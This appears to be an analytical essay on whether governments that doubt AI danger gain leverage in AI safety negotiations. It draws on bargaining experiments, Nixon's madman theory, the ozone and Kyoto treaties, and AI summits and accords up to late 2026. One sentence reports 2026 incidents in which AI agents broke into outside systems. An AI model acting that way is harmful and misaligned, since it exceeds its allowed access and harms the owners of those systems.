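Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs again settled less often when they knew their roles first, and a biased weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect, but the effect was much smaller. When they compared how well rival hypotheses fitted the new data, most of the weight moved to the hypothesis that knowing one's role makes no difference. They still call the replication a success because the results point the same way. A safer conclusion is that bias probably does cause some failures, and that the original experiment exaggerated how many.

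The evidence that taking a side changes what people expect is stronger. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann 2020), law students argued an insider-trading case before a mock Supreme Court in randomly assigned roles. Afterwards, more than half of those who argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who argued for the defendant. The students playing justices fell in between. Most students had known their roles for 40 minutes or less, and a class that had known them for five days was, if anything, less biased.

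Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "self-serving bias" because other researchers have found that the bias persists after people give up the role and can no longer gain from it. People may simply settle on a coherent story and then fit the evidence to it. If so, some of these mistakes are not self-deception, but the talks still fail.

Some conditions make the bias worse. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, ran simulated labour negotiations in which failure to settle led to a strike costly to both sides. Strikes lasted longer when the two sides' ideas of a fair outcome were more biased. The bias grew when the negotiators had more background information and when a strike would cost one side more than the other. It was smaller after bargaining than before. In a study by Stark and Milyavsky, law students with a high need for closure, who dislike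 leaving a question open, also showed more bias. AI talks involve complicated evidence, unequal costs and a question that nobody can yet settle.

### Teachers and trial lawyers

The students had little at stake, but similar behavior has been studied in disputes where real jobs and salaries depend on the result. School boards and teachers' unions in Pennsylvania commonly argue about pay by pointing to comparable districts nearby. Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996), in *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, asked both sides which districts they considered comparable. The unions listed higher-paying districts than the boards did, and strikes were more common where the salary gap between the lists was wider. According to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, little overlap between the lists strongly predicted a strike. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, present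 this as evidence that the laboratory finding holds in real disputes.

Autor's notes list some reasons for doubt. A union that was already planning a strike might have strategically named rich districts in its answers. Because nobody assigned biased negotiators to districts at random, something else, such as a history of bad relations, could also have caused both the different lists and the strikes. Even so, AI negotiators could easily make the mistake the study describes. A delegation that compares AI with ordinary software and one that compares it with nuclear weapons will each think its own proposal is fair and the other's is extreme.

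Experience does not seem to make lawyers less overconfident. Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2025) describes a study that compared lawyers' confidence before trial with the results. The lawyers were overconfident, and years in practice had no measurable effect. *Playing against an Apparent Opponent* (Landeo, Nikitin and Izmalkov, 2012) cites a survey that asked bankruptcy lawyers and judges about fee guidelines. Sixty per cent of the lawyers said that they always complied, but the judges put the figure at 18%.

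*Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008) compared rejected settlement offers with the verdicts that followed. More than 60% of the plaintiffs would have done better to accept the defence's last offer, and their average loss was over $40,000, according to Advocate Magazine's *Predictably irrational*. Defendants made the mistake less often, at a rate of 27%, but it usually cost them seven figures or more, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly. A government that refuses an AI agreement is more like the defendant, because refusing may turn out well most of the time but be ruinous when it does not.

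The study of refused offers cannot show whether stubbornness pays overall, because it covers only cases that reached a verdict. Kiser and his colleagues warn that their results may explain nothing about cases that settled. A plaintiff whose overconfidence frightened the defendant into a generous settlement would not appear in the data.

### When both sides expect to win

The cases so far involve two sides that both expect to do well. In 1973, the historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when countries disagree about their relative strength. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 60 from fighting. No division of the territory gives both of them 60, so they go to war, although the war leaves them only 80 in total.

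The political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argued in 2007 that rational governments would not fight for this reason. They considered situations in which war happens only if both sides prefer it to a settlement. Each side is optimistic because it knows something the other doesn't, such as the quality of a new weapon. If the first country sees that the second is also ready to fight, it should realise that the second must have good news too, and lower its estimate of its own chances. The second should reason the same way, until at least one of them would rather settle.

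Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar replied in 2011 that this result depends on how the model lets wars start. In Fey and Ramsay's setting, either side can secure peace by itself. In the usual model of a crisis, one country makes an offer and the other can accept it or fight. The first country doesn't know how strong its opponent is, so it must weigh a better settlement against the risk of refusal. If it is optimistic, it will offer little, and an opponent who is also optimistic will refuse and fight, even though both may have reasoned well from what they knew.

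An AI agreement looks more like Slantchev and Tarar's case, because either side can prevent it by refusing to sign. Fey and Ramsay's argument also relies on the demanding assumption that negotiators will treat the other side's confidence as a reason to doubt their own. The students in the accident case had no secret information, and each knew that the other had read the same file, but they still expected the judge to agree with them. A self-deceiver has a motive to explain away the other side's confidence.

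The object of each side's optimism also affects what it should learn from the other's readiness to walk away. If two governments each expect to win a race to build advanced AI, the war argument applies almost unchanged. Only one can win, so a rival's eagerness to race is bad news and should make a thoughtful government more willing to sign.

If both governments are optimistic that AI is safe, each draws the opposite inference from the other's confidence. A catastrophe would hurt both, so a calm rival is reassuring because it may have private evidence that the danger is small. Each government that sees the other refuse has some reason to think its own refusal was right. Fey and Ramsay's reasoning could bring two rational armies back to negotiations, but it could keep two rational disbelievers out of them. In the invented example, two sides that each see a benefit of 40 have a combined benefit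 of 80, which is already 40 less than the agreement's cost of 120, and reassuring each other would widen the shortfall.

Each government can take some reassurance from the other's calm if they examined the danger separately, because two independent assessments that agree are better evidence than one. If both assessments are right, reaching no agreement is the correct result. But if both governments relied on the same few companies' statements about their own models, the second government's calm adds very little evidence. Each may count the other's calm as confirmation without knowing what it was based on.

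Optimism can also delay an agreement that both sides would eventually accept. *Pretrial negotiations under optimism*, a study of lawsuits, describes excessive optimism as a major cause of delay, especially when the parties gradually learn how strong their cases are. A litigant who expects the next piece of evidence to favour him has a reason to wait for it. Similarly, a worried government may expect the next round of model tests to frighten its rival, while the rival expects them to reassure everyone, so both would prefer to talk later.

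### What the belief costs at home

The disbeliever can lose even if the talks go well, because a government that believes AI is safe will also believe it when it sets its own budget. Landeo, Nikitin and Izmalkov include this effect in their model of accidents and lawsuits. A company first decides how much to spend on preventing accidents. If an accident happens, the victim knows how much money she has lost and makes a single settlement demand, which the company accepts or refuses. Both sides have self-serving beliefs about the other damages a court would award, such as compensation for pain. The company underestimates what it would have to pay, which makes it harder to settle with after an accident and also leads it to spend less on prevention, so accidents become more common.

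Suppose that in the invented example, her government can also buy five safety measures at home. Each costs 15, and they would actually reduce its expected losses by 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10. A government that judges the danger accurately buys the first four, for a net gain of 80. A government that sees only part of the danger undervalues every measure and the agreement by the same proportion.

| Share of the danger it sees | True gain from the agreement | Measures it buys | True gain from the measures | Total |
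|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 4 | 80 | 120 |
| Three-fifths | 60 | 3 | 75 | 135 |
| Two-fifths | 70 | 2 | 60 | 130 |
| One-fifth | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| One-tenth | No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The deepest disbelief that still allowed an agreement gave the best negotiating result, but here it leaves the government worse off than if it had seen the facts correctly. Mild disbelief still helps the government. It might not if the measures at home were more valuable, because a government that skipped one would lose more. The table also assumes that the measures protect only the government that buys them. If they protect its counterpart as well, the counterpart gives up more for the agreement and is less safe afterwards.

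Strategic delegation avoids this loss. A government could send a sceptic who sees only one-fifth of the danger, and gain 80 from the agreement and 80 at home, as long as the sceptic has no say over the domestic budget.

The same belief makes a government refuse good offers. A disbeliever who sees a benefit of 40 turns down an even split at 60, missing a true gain of 40, and believes she has saved her country 20. She would also refuse smaller offers, such as a shared hotline for AI incidents that would cost her 15 and is truly worth 30 but seems to her worth only 12.

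### Do better terms make up for failed talks?

A disbeliever who sees two-fifths of the danger gains 70 if her counterpart gives way and nothing if it insists on an even split. An accurate negotiator gains 40 either way, so the disbeliever does better in the talks only if they fail less than about 43% of the time. At the 35% failure rate of ordinary pairs in the accident case, she would average 45.5, slightly more than the accurate negotiator. But her government would also lose 20 by neglecting safety measures at home, leaving it worse off overall than with an accurate negotiator. The comparison is rough because it assumes accurate negotiators always reach agreement, and because both sides were biased in the accident case.

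Theorists disagree about whether taking a hard line is worthwhile. In Bar-Gill's model, moderate optimism helps a negotiator because the two sides split the difference between their limits. In a 2002 model by Farmer and Pecorino, which Landeo reviews, bias works as a commitment device for the person who receives a settlement offer, but makes talks more likely to fail. Landeo and colleagues find that bias commits both litigants to tougher positions but leaves the injured party, who makes the demand, worse off. In their model, each litigant wrongly assumes that the other shares her beliefs, so she cannot allow for her opponent's bias. This may describe many talks better than Bar-Gill's model does.

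To settle the matter, a study would have to record both how often talks failed and how the parties divided the gains when they succeeded. Colzani and Santos-Pinto (2021) recorded both in *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* They gave 190 people in Lausanne a general-knowledge quiz, easy for half of them and hard for the other half. People tend to overrate their rank on an easy quiz and underrate it on a hard one, so the difficulty changed their confidence without changing their ability. The experimenters then paired them to divide 39 or 20 Swiss francs, depending on how well the pair had done together. Each person knew which of the two had scored higher. Pairs had ten minutes to agree by computer, and if they failed, both got nothing.

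Pairs who had taken the easy quiz failed to reach agreement 15% of the time, against 4% for the hard quiz. With 95 pairs, that is about seven failures against two. All of the extra failures came when there was little to share. Of the easy-quiz pairs with 20 francs to divide, 28% reached no agreement. Easy-quiz pairs with 39 francs made more ambitious opening proposals but then gave ground. All of them reached agreement, and most split the money equally.

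This result does not favour the disbeliever, since the confident pairs lost more deals and gained little in the deals they made. But both partners had taken the same quiz, so both tended to be overconfident, and neither could exploit a more realistic opponent. The accident experiments have the same limitation, because both the plaintiff and the defendant knew their roles. If both sides push equally hard, their demands can cancel out in the price and still cause negotiations to fail. None of these experiments tested the case where the theory predicts the largest gains, in which only one side holds the mistaken belief and the other side knows about it.

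Laboratory failure rates may also be lower than those of real negotiations. In *Negotiation Impasses*, Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2021) reviewed the tasks researchers use to study failed negotiations and found that the tasks push people towards agreement. They add that even when a bargaining range exists, the two sides may not want a deal equally. Students who have come to a laboratory to negotiate usually expect to reach a deal. A government that sees little danger from AI may not negotiate at all, and experiments of this kind would not count that as a failure.

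## Have sceptical or seemingly irrational parties won better terms in earlier diplomacy?

Diplomatic history offers closer examples than the bargaining experiments do of a mistaken negotiator facing a better-informed one. Some leaders have let their opponents think them irrational, but leaders with a reputation for madness have mostly done no better than other leaders, and often worse. Governments that doubted the science behind an environmental treaty others wanted often got easier terms, but the treaty could hardly have done without most of them.

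### Nixon and the madman theory

The madman theory holds that a leader can coerce others more easily if they think him irrational. McManus (2019), in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, credits the fullest early version to the strategist Daniel Ellsberg, who gave a lecture on it in 1959. Ellsberg imagined a "blackmailer" who threatens a war that would ruin his own country too. Opponents would not believe this threat from a sensible leader, but they might believe there was a 1% chance that an unpredictable one would carry it out. Suppose the opponent would lose 1,000 in a war and 5 by giving in. A 1% chance of war is an expected loss of 10, so the opponent should give in.

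Ellsberg also described a blackmailer who is consistent and rational but whose values or expectations would surprise his opponent. A negotiator who sincerely disbelieves in AI risk resembles this blackmailer, because she weighs gains and losses sensibly but starts from a probability that her counterpart thinks is wrong. Ellsberg later told McManus that he had meant his theory as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave, not as advice to American leaders.

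Richard Nixon named the "madman theory". He told his aide H. R. Haldeman that he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he "might do anything to stop the war". His staff would let slip that he was obsessed with Communism and had his hand on the nuclear button, and he expected Ho Chi Minh to come to Paris within two days to beg for peace.

In 1969 Nixon tried to look mad by raising the alert level of some American nuclear forces, hoping to frighten the Soviet Union into pushing North Vietnam to negotiate (Seitz and Talmadge, 2025, *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work*). The Soviets eventually noticed but could not tell what the alert meant, and there is some evidence that they took it as a warning about their border war with China. The Vietnam War did not end on American terms, and an article hosted by Tufts University adds that, according to several accounts, Nixon's attempts to look mad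 won him no concessions.

Nixon was pretending, so his failure is mainly evidence about bluffing. As vice president, he had correctly judged that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was bluffing when he threatened to risk nuclear war over Berlin. A sincere sceptic in AI talks also has an easier message to convey. Soviet officials had to guess the purpose of Nixon's unexplained alert, but a government that refuses to sign an AI agreement because it thinks the danger is small can say so.

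### What a reputation for madness does

Nixon is one case, and a leader's failures may have many causes. McManus (2020) compared many leaders in *Crazy Like a Fox?*. Research assistants searched English-language newspapers from 1986 to 2010 for passages that put words such as "crazy", "insane" or "irrational" close to "leader", "president" or "prime minister" (*Online Appendix to "Crazy like a Fox?"*). They read each result to check that it described a country's current leader. McManus then adjusted the counts for how much coverage a leader of that country would normally get, so that American presidents did not look mad merely because newspapers often write about them.

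She used these scores in two tests. The first measured how often other states started military disputes, meaning threats, displays or uses of force, with leaders who had such a reputation. It covered 62,384 observations, each of one pair of leaders in one year. The second used 759 disputes to check whether the target responded with military action of its own. If a leader coerces well, targets should back down.

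| Leader's reputation | Do others start disputes with him? | Do his targets fight back? |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly mad | Much more often | More often |
| Slightly mad | About 1.4 times as often | No clear difference, but less often if his country is the weaker one |

A strong reputation for madness therefore seems to make others more likely to start disputes with a leader. This finding is fairly solid. McManus allowed for leaders' recent disputes and used their reputations from the year before, since newspapers might call a leader mad because he is always in conflicts. The result also held when she compared only leaders from similar regimes with similar records.

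The finding about targets fighting back is less certain. Leaders with a strong reputation for madness started only about 14 of the 759 disputes, and the effect disappears when McManus averages a leader's reputation over five or ten years.

The only benefit was that targets fought back less often against leaders whom the press called slightly mad and whose countries held less than about 40% of the two sides' combined military strength. This result comes from a correction McManus published after finding an error in how she had coded military strength. Mild disbelief was also safer in the invented AI agreement, where extreme disbelief prevented a deal.

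McManus thinks madness backfires because a threat works only with a promise not to harm someone who complies. Someone who hears "stop or I'll shoot" will stop if stopping makes her safe, but if she thinks the speaker may shoot anyway, she may as well resist. In support of this, a strong reputation for madness hurt leaders more in disputes when their country was the stronger one, and so more dangerous to appease. But in the test of who starts disputes, madness did more harm to leaders of weaker countries.

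A disbeliever could face a similar problem after she signs. If she still thinks a pause in AI development is pointless, and accepted it only because the other side took on most of the burden, the other side has reason to wonder whether she will keep to it.

### Madness about one thing or about everything

Some theoretical work is more favourable to the madman strategy. In a model by Avidit Acharya and Edoardo Grillo, which McManus reviews, a rational leader sometimes gets better terms by pretending to be crazy. Psychologists have also found that negotiators who show anger or volatility can win concessions. McManus suggests that researchers disagree partly because they mean different things by madness. She distinguishes leaders who pursue extreme preferences rationally from those who sometimes act without weighing the consequences. She also distinguishes madness about one issue from madness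 that affects everything a leader does.

| | Extreme preferences | Acts without weighing consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **On one issue** | Helpful (Hitler over the Sudetenland) | Possibly helpful (Khrushchev over Berlin) |
| **On everything** | Harmful (Saddam Hussein) | Harmful (Muammar al-Qaddafi) |

In 1938, British leaders believed that Hitler would go to war to bring German nationals into one state, and that he wanted little beyond that. His threat was therefore credible, and giving way seemed likely to bring lasting peace. They underestimated his aims, and he got the territory. Khrushchev's opponents, by contrast, thought he might start a war in anger but were determined enough to run the risk.

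A reputation for madness about everything made American officials less willing to bargain at all. Ronald Reagan called Qaddafi the "mad dog of the Middle East", and his officials doubted that Qaddafi weighed consequences. In 1986, American aircraft bombed targets in Libya, including the barracks where Qaddafi lived. McManus argues that Reagan's officials probably hoped to kill him, since they did not expect to influence him. American officials also thought another conflict with Saddam Hussein was inevitable, which made removing him more attractive.

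Four cases cannot prove the theory, and McManus says that other factors affected each outcome. Military power is an obvious one, since Hitler and Khrushchev led countries that could do enormous damage, while Saddam and Qaddafi were far weaker than the United States. McManus replies that Saddam's and Qaddafi's reputations still hurt them, because the United States would probably have tolerated more from a weak leader who seemed sane. Even if so, this does not show that Hitler's reputation helped him more than his army did.

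If the theory is right, a government that doubts only the danger from AI is in the best position, because its counterpart can make concessions on AI without expecting the same demands over trade or arms control. A government that scorns all international rules would find it harder to get concessions, since the other side would expect further demands and might not trust it to keep an agreement. McManus is writing about bargaining under the threat of force, though, and a government that only refuses to sign an AI agreement is less frightening than Qaddafi was.

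### The public at home

Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius?*, ran five survey experiments and found that perceived madness gives leaders limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries but has significant drawbacks at home, where voters may also see them as mad. The results are more favourable to the madman theory than most earlier research, but unlike ministers, survey respondents do not have to live with the consequences of their choices.

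Domestic disapproval can weaken a leader's bargaining position too, because foreign governments may doubt that an unpopular policy will last. Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* applies this to the American trade war of 2025. In 2017, Donald Trump reportedly told his trade representative to warn South Korea that "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute". In 2025, he paused his new tariffs for 90 days after voters and businesses reacted badly, before he had concluded any deals. He then cut tariffs on China from 145% to 30% without getting specific concessions. Nixon kept his own attempt to look mad secret from the American public, partly because he feared this kind of reaction.

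Trump won some concessions, including from Britain, but Seitz and Talmadge credit these mostly to American economic strength and doubt that his erratic manner helped. They think unpredictability works poorly against strong partners such as China and the European Union. Fortune (2026) sees some use for limited ambiguity, such as the United States' refusal to say whether it would defend Taiwan, but not for volatility without clear aims.

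An envoy can doubt that AI is dangerous without looking unstable, so she may escape these drawbacks. She would still face them if her own public feared AI, and her counterpart could then wait for voters to push her government towards a deal.

### Doubts about the ozone layer

Environmental treaties offer a closer parallel to AI talks than nuclear threats do, because the governments disagreed about evidence of a shared danger. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, were destroying the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. By the early 1980s, the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had restricted CFC sprays and wanted others to follow. The European Community, with Britain and France among the most reluctant members, thought the evidence was too weak to justify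 doing so. It offered to limit production capacity, though its factories already had plenty of unused capacity.

The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its parties to do research and share information but set no limit on CFCs, so the doubters got almost exactly what they wanted. They were among the world's largest CFC producers, and controls without them would have achieved much less. They could have blocked controls just as easily if they had accepted the science and objected only to the cost.

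Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Nobody yet knew why, and the delegations negotiating limits largely set the finding aside. The United States wanted eventual cuts of 95%, while the European Community first offered a freeze. Under the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, about midway between the two positions.

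The invented example would predict an even split between two sides of similar strength, and the split does not show whether European doubts moved the figure. Several parties won special terms for reasons unrelated to doubt. The Soviet Union could count factories it was already building under its five-year plan. Developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years, and European Community members could meet their consumption limits jointly.

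Some Europeans suspected that American companies had substitutes ready to sell, and American officials suspected that the Europeans were protecting their chemical industry. So the Americans do not seem to have taken the Europeans' doubts purely at face value.

Later events suggest that some of the doubt was real. In March 1988, an international panel of more than 100 scientists concluded that ozone had thinned over the northern hemisphere as well and that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic loss. Earlier that month, DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, had told American senators that the evidence did not justify steep cuts. Within days of the panel's report, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. A year later, the European Community agreed to give them up by the end of the century. But the protocol had also created a market for substitutes, which the chemical companies were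 developing, so a firm that had only pretended to doubt might have changed its position at the same time.

China and India are a useful comparison because they did not rely on scientific doubt. They had stayed out of the protocol and could have made enough CFCs to offset much of what others were cutting. They wanted help paying for the switch to substitutes. In London in 1990, the parties created a $160 million fund for developing countries, which would rise to $240 million if China and India both joined.

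### Uncertainty and the Kyoto Protocol

In the talks that led to the United Nations climate convention of 1992, European governments wanted industrial countries to commit to returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The administration of George H. W. Bush, citing cost and scientific uncertainty, refused a binding target. Bush confirmed that he would attend the signing in Rio de Janeiro only after negotiators had settled on a text that made the 1990 level an aim, not an obligation. The United States was then the world's largest emitter, so other governments had strong reasons to keep it in the agreement, whatever they thought of its doubts.

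By the Kyoto conference of 1997, the American government accepted climate science and bargained over cost. The Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. This looks like commitment in Schelling's sense, because the negotiators could not overrule the Senate. The European Union had proposed a 15% cut for all industrial countries, but the United States accepted a 7% cut and won the right to trade emission allowances. Australia, citing its dependence on fossil fuels, got permission to raise its emissions by 8%.

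Saudi Arabia was among the most persistent doubters of climate science, and it also wanted compensation for lost oil sales. It got clauses asking industrial countries to limit the harm their climate policies did to others, but no guarantee of payment. Saudi Arabia could delay the negotiations because they ran by consensus, but the climate treaty could enter into force without its signature.

Russia gained the power to block the protocol when George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, citing its cost, the exemption of China and India, and gaps in scientific knowledge. To take effect, the treaty needed ratification by industrial countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36% and Russia for about 17%, so without them the other countries could reach only 47%.

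Later that year, the other parties roughly doubled the credit that Russia could claim for its forests. In 2003, Vladimir Putin joked that a warmer Russia would spend less on fur coats, and in 2004 the Russian Academy of Sciences advised him that the Kyoto Protocol had no scientific basis. That May, the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. Putin said the deal would help with Kyoto, and Russia ratified the treaty in November.

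No new measurement had changed Russian minds. The European Union had offered a trade deal, which suggests that it thought Russia's doubts were open to bargaining. Putin's own doubts, if he had them, were not strong enough to keep Russia out of the Kyoto Protocol. His economic adviser Andrei Illarionov looks more sincere, because he attacked the treaty fiercely and continued to do so. Russia also stood to gain from joining, since its emissions had fallen by about a third since 1990 and it could sell the allowances it did not need.

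| Party and date | Did it publicly doubt the science? | Did the others need it? | What it won |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Community, 1985 | Yes | Yes | No limits on CFCs |
| China and India, 1990 | No | Yes | A fund to pay for substitutes |
| United States, 1992 | Yes | Yes | An aim instead of a binding target |
| Saudi Arabia, 1997 | Yes | Much less | Clauses on side effects, without guaranteed payment |
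| Japan, 2001 | No | Yes | Generous forest credits |
| Russia, 2001–2004 | Yes | Yes | More forest credits and a trade deal |

Every party that the others needed got something substantial, whether or not it doubted the science. Saudi Arabia had doubts but less power, and it got little. Six cases are too few to settle the question, and they differ in many other ways, but the power to block an agreement explains the pattern on its own.

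Doubt about the science may still have helped in ways the record cannot show, by making a refusal easier to believe or easier to defend to voters. Testing this would require two countries with similar bargaining power in the same talks, only one of which doubted the science. Japan and Russia in 2001 are the closest case, since either could have kept the Kyoto Protocol from taking effect once the United States had left. Both got generous forest credits that year, and Japan got them without disputing the science.

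## Do talks about AI show the pattern?

No AI agreement yet divides the burden among countries as the Kyoto Protocol did, so there are fewer concessions to examine. Between the Paris summit of February 2025 and the start of December 2026, American leaders openly played down the danger while other governments and several AI companies asked for more caution. The agreements from these talks are voluntary or vague, but there is little sign that anyone accepted worse terms because a sceptic seemed sincere.

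A case fits the theory only if the doubter means what she says, the other side can see that she does, and a worried party gives something up as a result. Leaders' stated views are easy to find in speeches and posts, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a leader means them, so the most useful evidence concerns what the worried party gave up.

### How far informed people disagree

A leader who rates the danger low may have weighed the evidence fairly and reached a view many experts share. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Yet most thought superhuman AI was more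 likely to turn out well than badly.

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, gave a median 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among AI specialists was 3%. Both studies came before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, so the same people might answer differently now.

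The institute later brought together 22 people from the two camps. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. After weeks of reading and discussing the arguments, neither group had changed its estimate much. None of them was bargaining over anything, so deliberate exaggeration is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

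Suppose, as in the invented example, that an agreement would halve the risk of a catastrophe in which each side would lose 1,000. The worried group would value the agreement at 100 and the sceptics at 0.6. Together these would not cover a cost of 120, so there would be no deal, even though nobody had skewed an estimate to get better terms.

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has for years dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival. Meta had a commercial interest in that view, but people without such an interest hold similar ones. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", which businesses and governments will adopt over decades, leaving time to correct mistakes. A minister can find respected experts who share almost any estimate of the risk, so a low estimate is little evidence of her motives.

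### Two refusals in Paris

At the first AI safety summit, in Britain in 2023, the United States, Britain and China signed a declaration that recognised AI's potential for catastrophic harm. By the Paris summit of February 2025, the French hosts had widened the agenda to include investment, jobs and energy. Vice President JD Vance told the meeting that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He said that safety concerns still mattered, but warned that large companies asking for safety rules might want them to protect themselves from competitors.

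Vance wanted other governments, especially the European Union, to regulate American technology companies lightly. About 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not.

Britain gave almost the opposite reason for its refusal. Its government said the declaration lacked practical clarity about global governance and did too little on the harder questions of national security. It may also have wanted to stay close to Washington. A government that thought the declaration too weak on security therefore made the same choice as one that disliked its emphasis on safety. A counterpart who took every refusal as a sign of disbelief would have misread Britain.

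The refusals won few concessions from the worried side. The declaration was not binding, and France had moved the emphasis away from catastrophic risk before Vance spoke. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had no vote but called the summit a missed opportunity.

The European Commission came closer to a concession in the same week, when it announced that it would withdraw a proposed law making it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. It said it saw no prospect of agreement on the proposal, and the technology commissioner denied that American pressure was the reason. European companies had already been complaining about regulation, and the Commission was trying to cut it. The proposal also dealt with compensation for ordinary injuries, so its withdrawal is weak evidence of how governments bargain over catastrophes.

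### The President and the companies

In September 2026, the President of the United States was sceptical and the companies were worried. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He did not ask anyone to stop training. The first of his three proposed steps was to put outside evaluators inside each company, and the last was an understanding between democratic and authoritarian governments. He needed the American government's help because some forms of coordination between companies raise legal problems.

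Two days later, Donald Trump called some of the warnings a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he added, according to The New Daily's *Trump: Only AI safeguard needed is 'high IQ president'* (2026). He argued that Washington already has strong powers over the companies and that slowing down could hand China an advantage. EURweb's *Trump Says He's the AI Guardrail* points out that he was not arguing that government has no part to play. Vance told reporters that AI companies asking for regulation looked "like a bit of a Trojan Horse", according to The National Memo's *'High IQ' Trump Says Nobody But He Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence*.

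On 29 September, Trump nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI.) Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

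| What Amodei had asked for | What the Accord contains |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with access like an employee's, who check training as well as finished models and report incidents | An outside auditor or evaluator for each company, who checks whether its controls work |
| Common safety standards | Regular meetings to develop standards |
| Limits on the pace of unchecked progress | None |
| Government support for coordination between companies | A remark that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time |

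Each company also promised an internal team to test its controls and a board committee to oversee them. The Accord created no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

At first, this looks like the commitment route. Trump saw little danger and refused to do much about it, and the worried companies signed something far weaker than Amodei's plan. His position was well known, and some of the evidence suggests he meant what he said. He revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025, when no counterpart was offering him anything for his doubts.

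Trump's remarks are about more than risk, though. A president who thinks the winner of the race takes everything would resist a slowdown even if he rated the danger quite high, because he would overrate what he was giving up. Party politics could also explain his remarks, since Barack Obama and Kamala Harris were both calling for AI laws that month and technology investors had given heavily to Republicans. Or he could have been bluffing to keep the companies' requests small. All these explanations are consistent with the same posts, and no public evidence distinguishes between them.

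The companies' acceptance of the Accord does not show that they gave way to Trump's disbelief either. Only the government could give them legal cover to coordinate, and a president who accepted the danger but disliked regulation could have withheld it just as easily. Power therefore explains the result here, as it did at Kyoto. Not all the signatories wanted more than the Accord offered, since Nvidia sells the chips and Meta had not backed a slowdown. Nor did the worried companies give Trump anything of value in return for his signature.

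Trump also moved. In 15 days he went from saying that AI needed no guardrail but himself to signing a paper on outside audits.

Amodei then asked for more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, welcomed the Accord as a step towards what he wanted and proposed a federal law with five parts:

- Companies would have to assess risks before training or using a powerful model.
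- Regulators could block a model that failed independent tests.
- Outside evaluators would work inside every leading company.
- A new model could not help to build its successor for 60 to 90 days.
- Developers would have to meet rising safety standards before making more capable systems.

A worried party that had concluded the other side would never move should have lowered its demands, but Amodei raised his. He was also addressing Congress. A new Congress will meet in January, as Gupta notes in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, and the President's party lost ground in the November elections. Such an appeal over the negotiator's head makes a sceptical envoy less useful, though it may fail because a president can veto a law.

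One sentence in the second essay does suggest a concession, where Amodei writes that pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". If he dropped the idea only because others would refuse, their refusal would have spared them a demand. But he thinks a pause would be a mistake anyway, since it could let authoritarian states build advanced AI first and would delay benefits such as new medicines. Some lawmakers want far more than he does. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

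### Washington and Beijing

The American president has sounded less worried about AI in public than his Chinese counterpart. In the summer of 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI should be "always under human control" and called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. In 2025, China signed the Paris declaration and proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. It wants a say in the rules and access to advanced chips that the United States will not sell to it.

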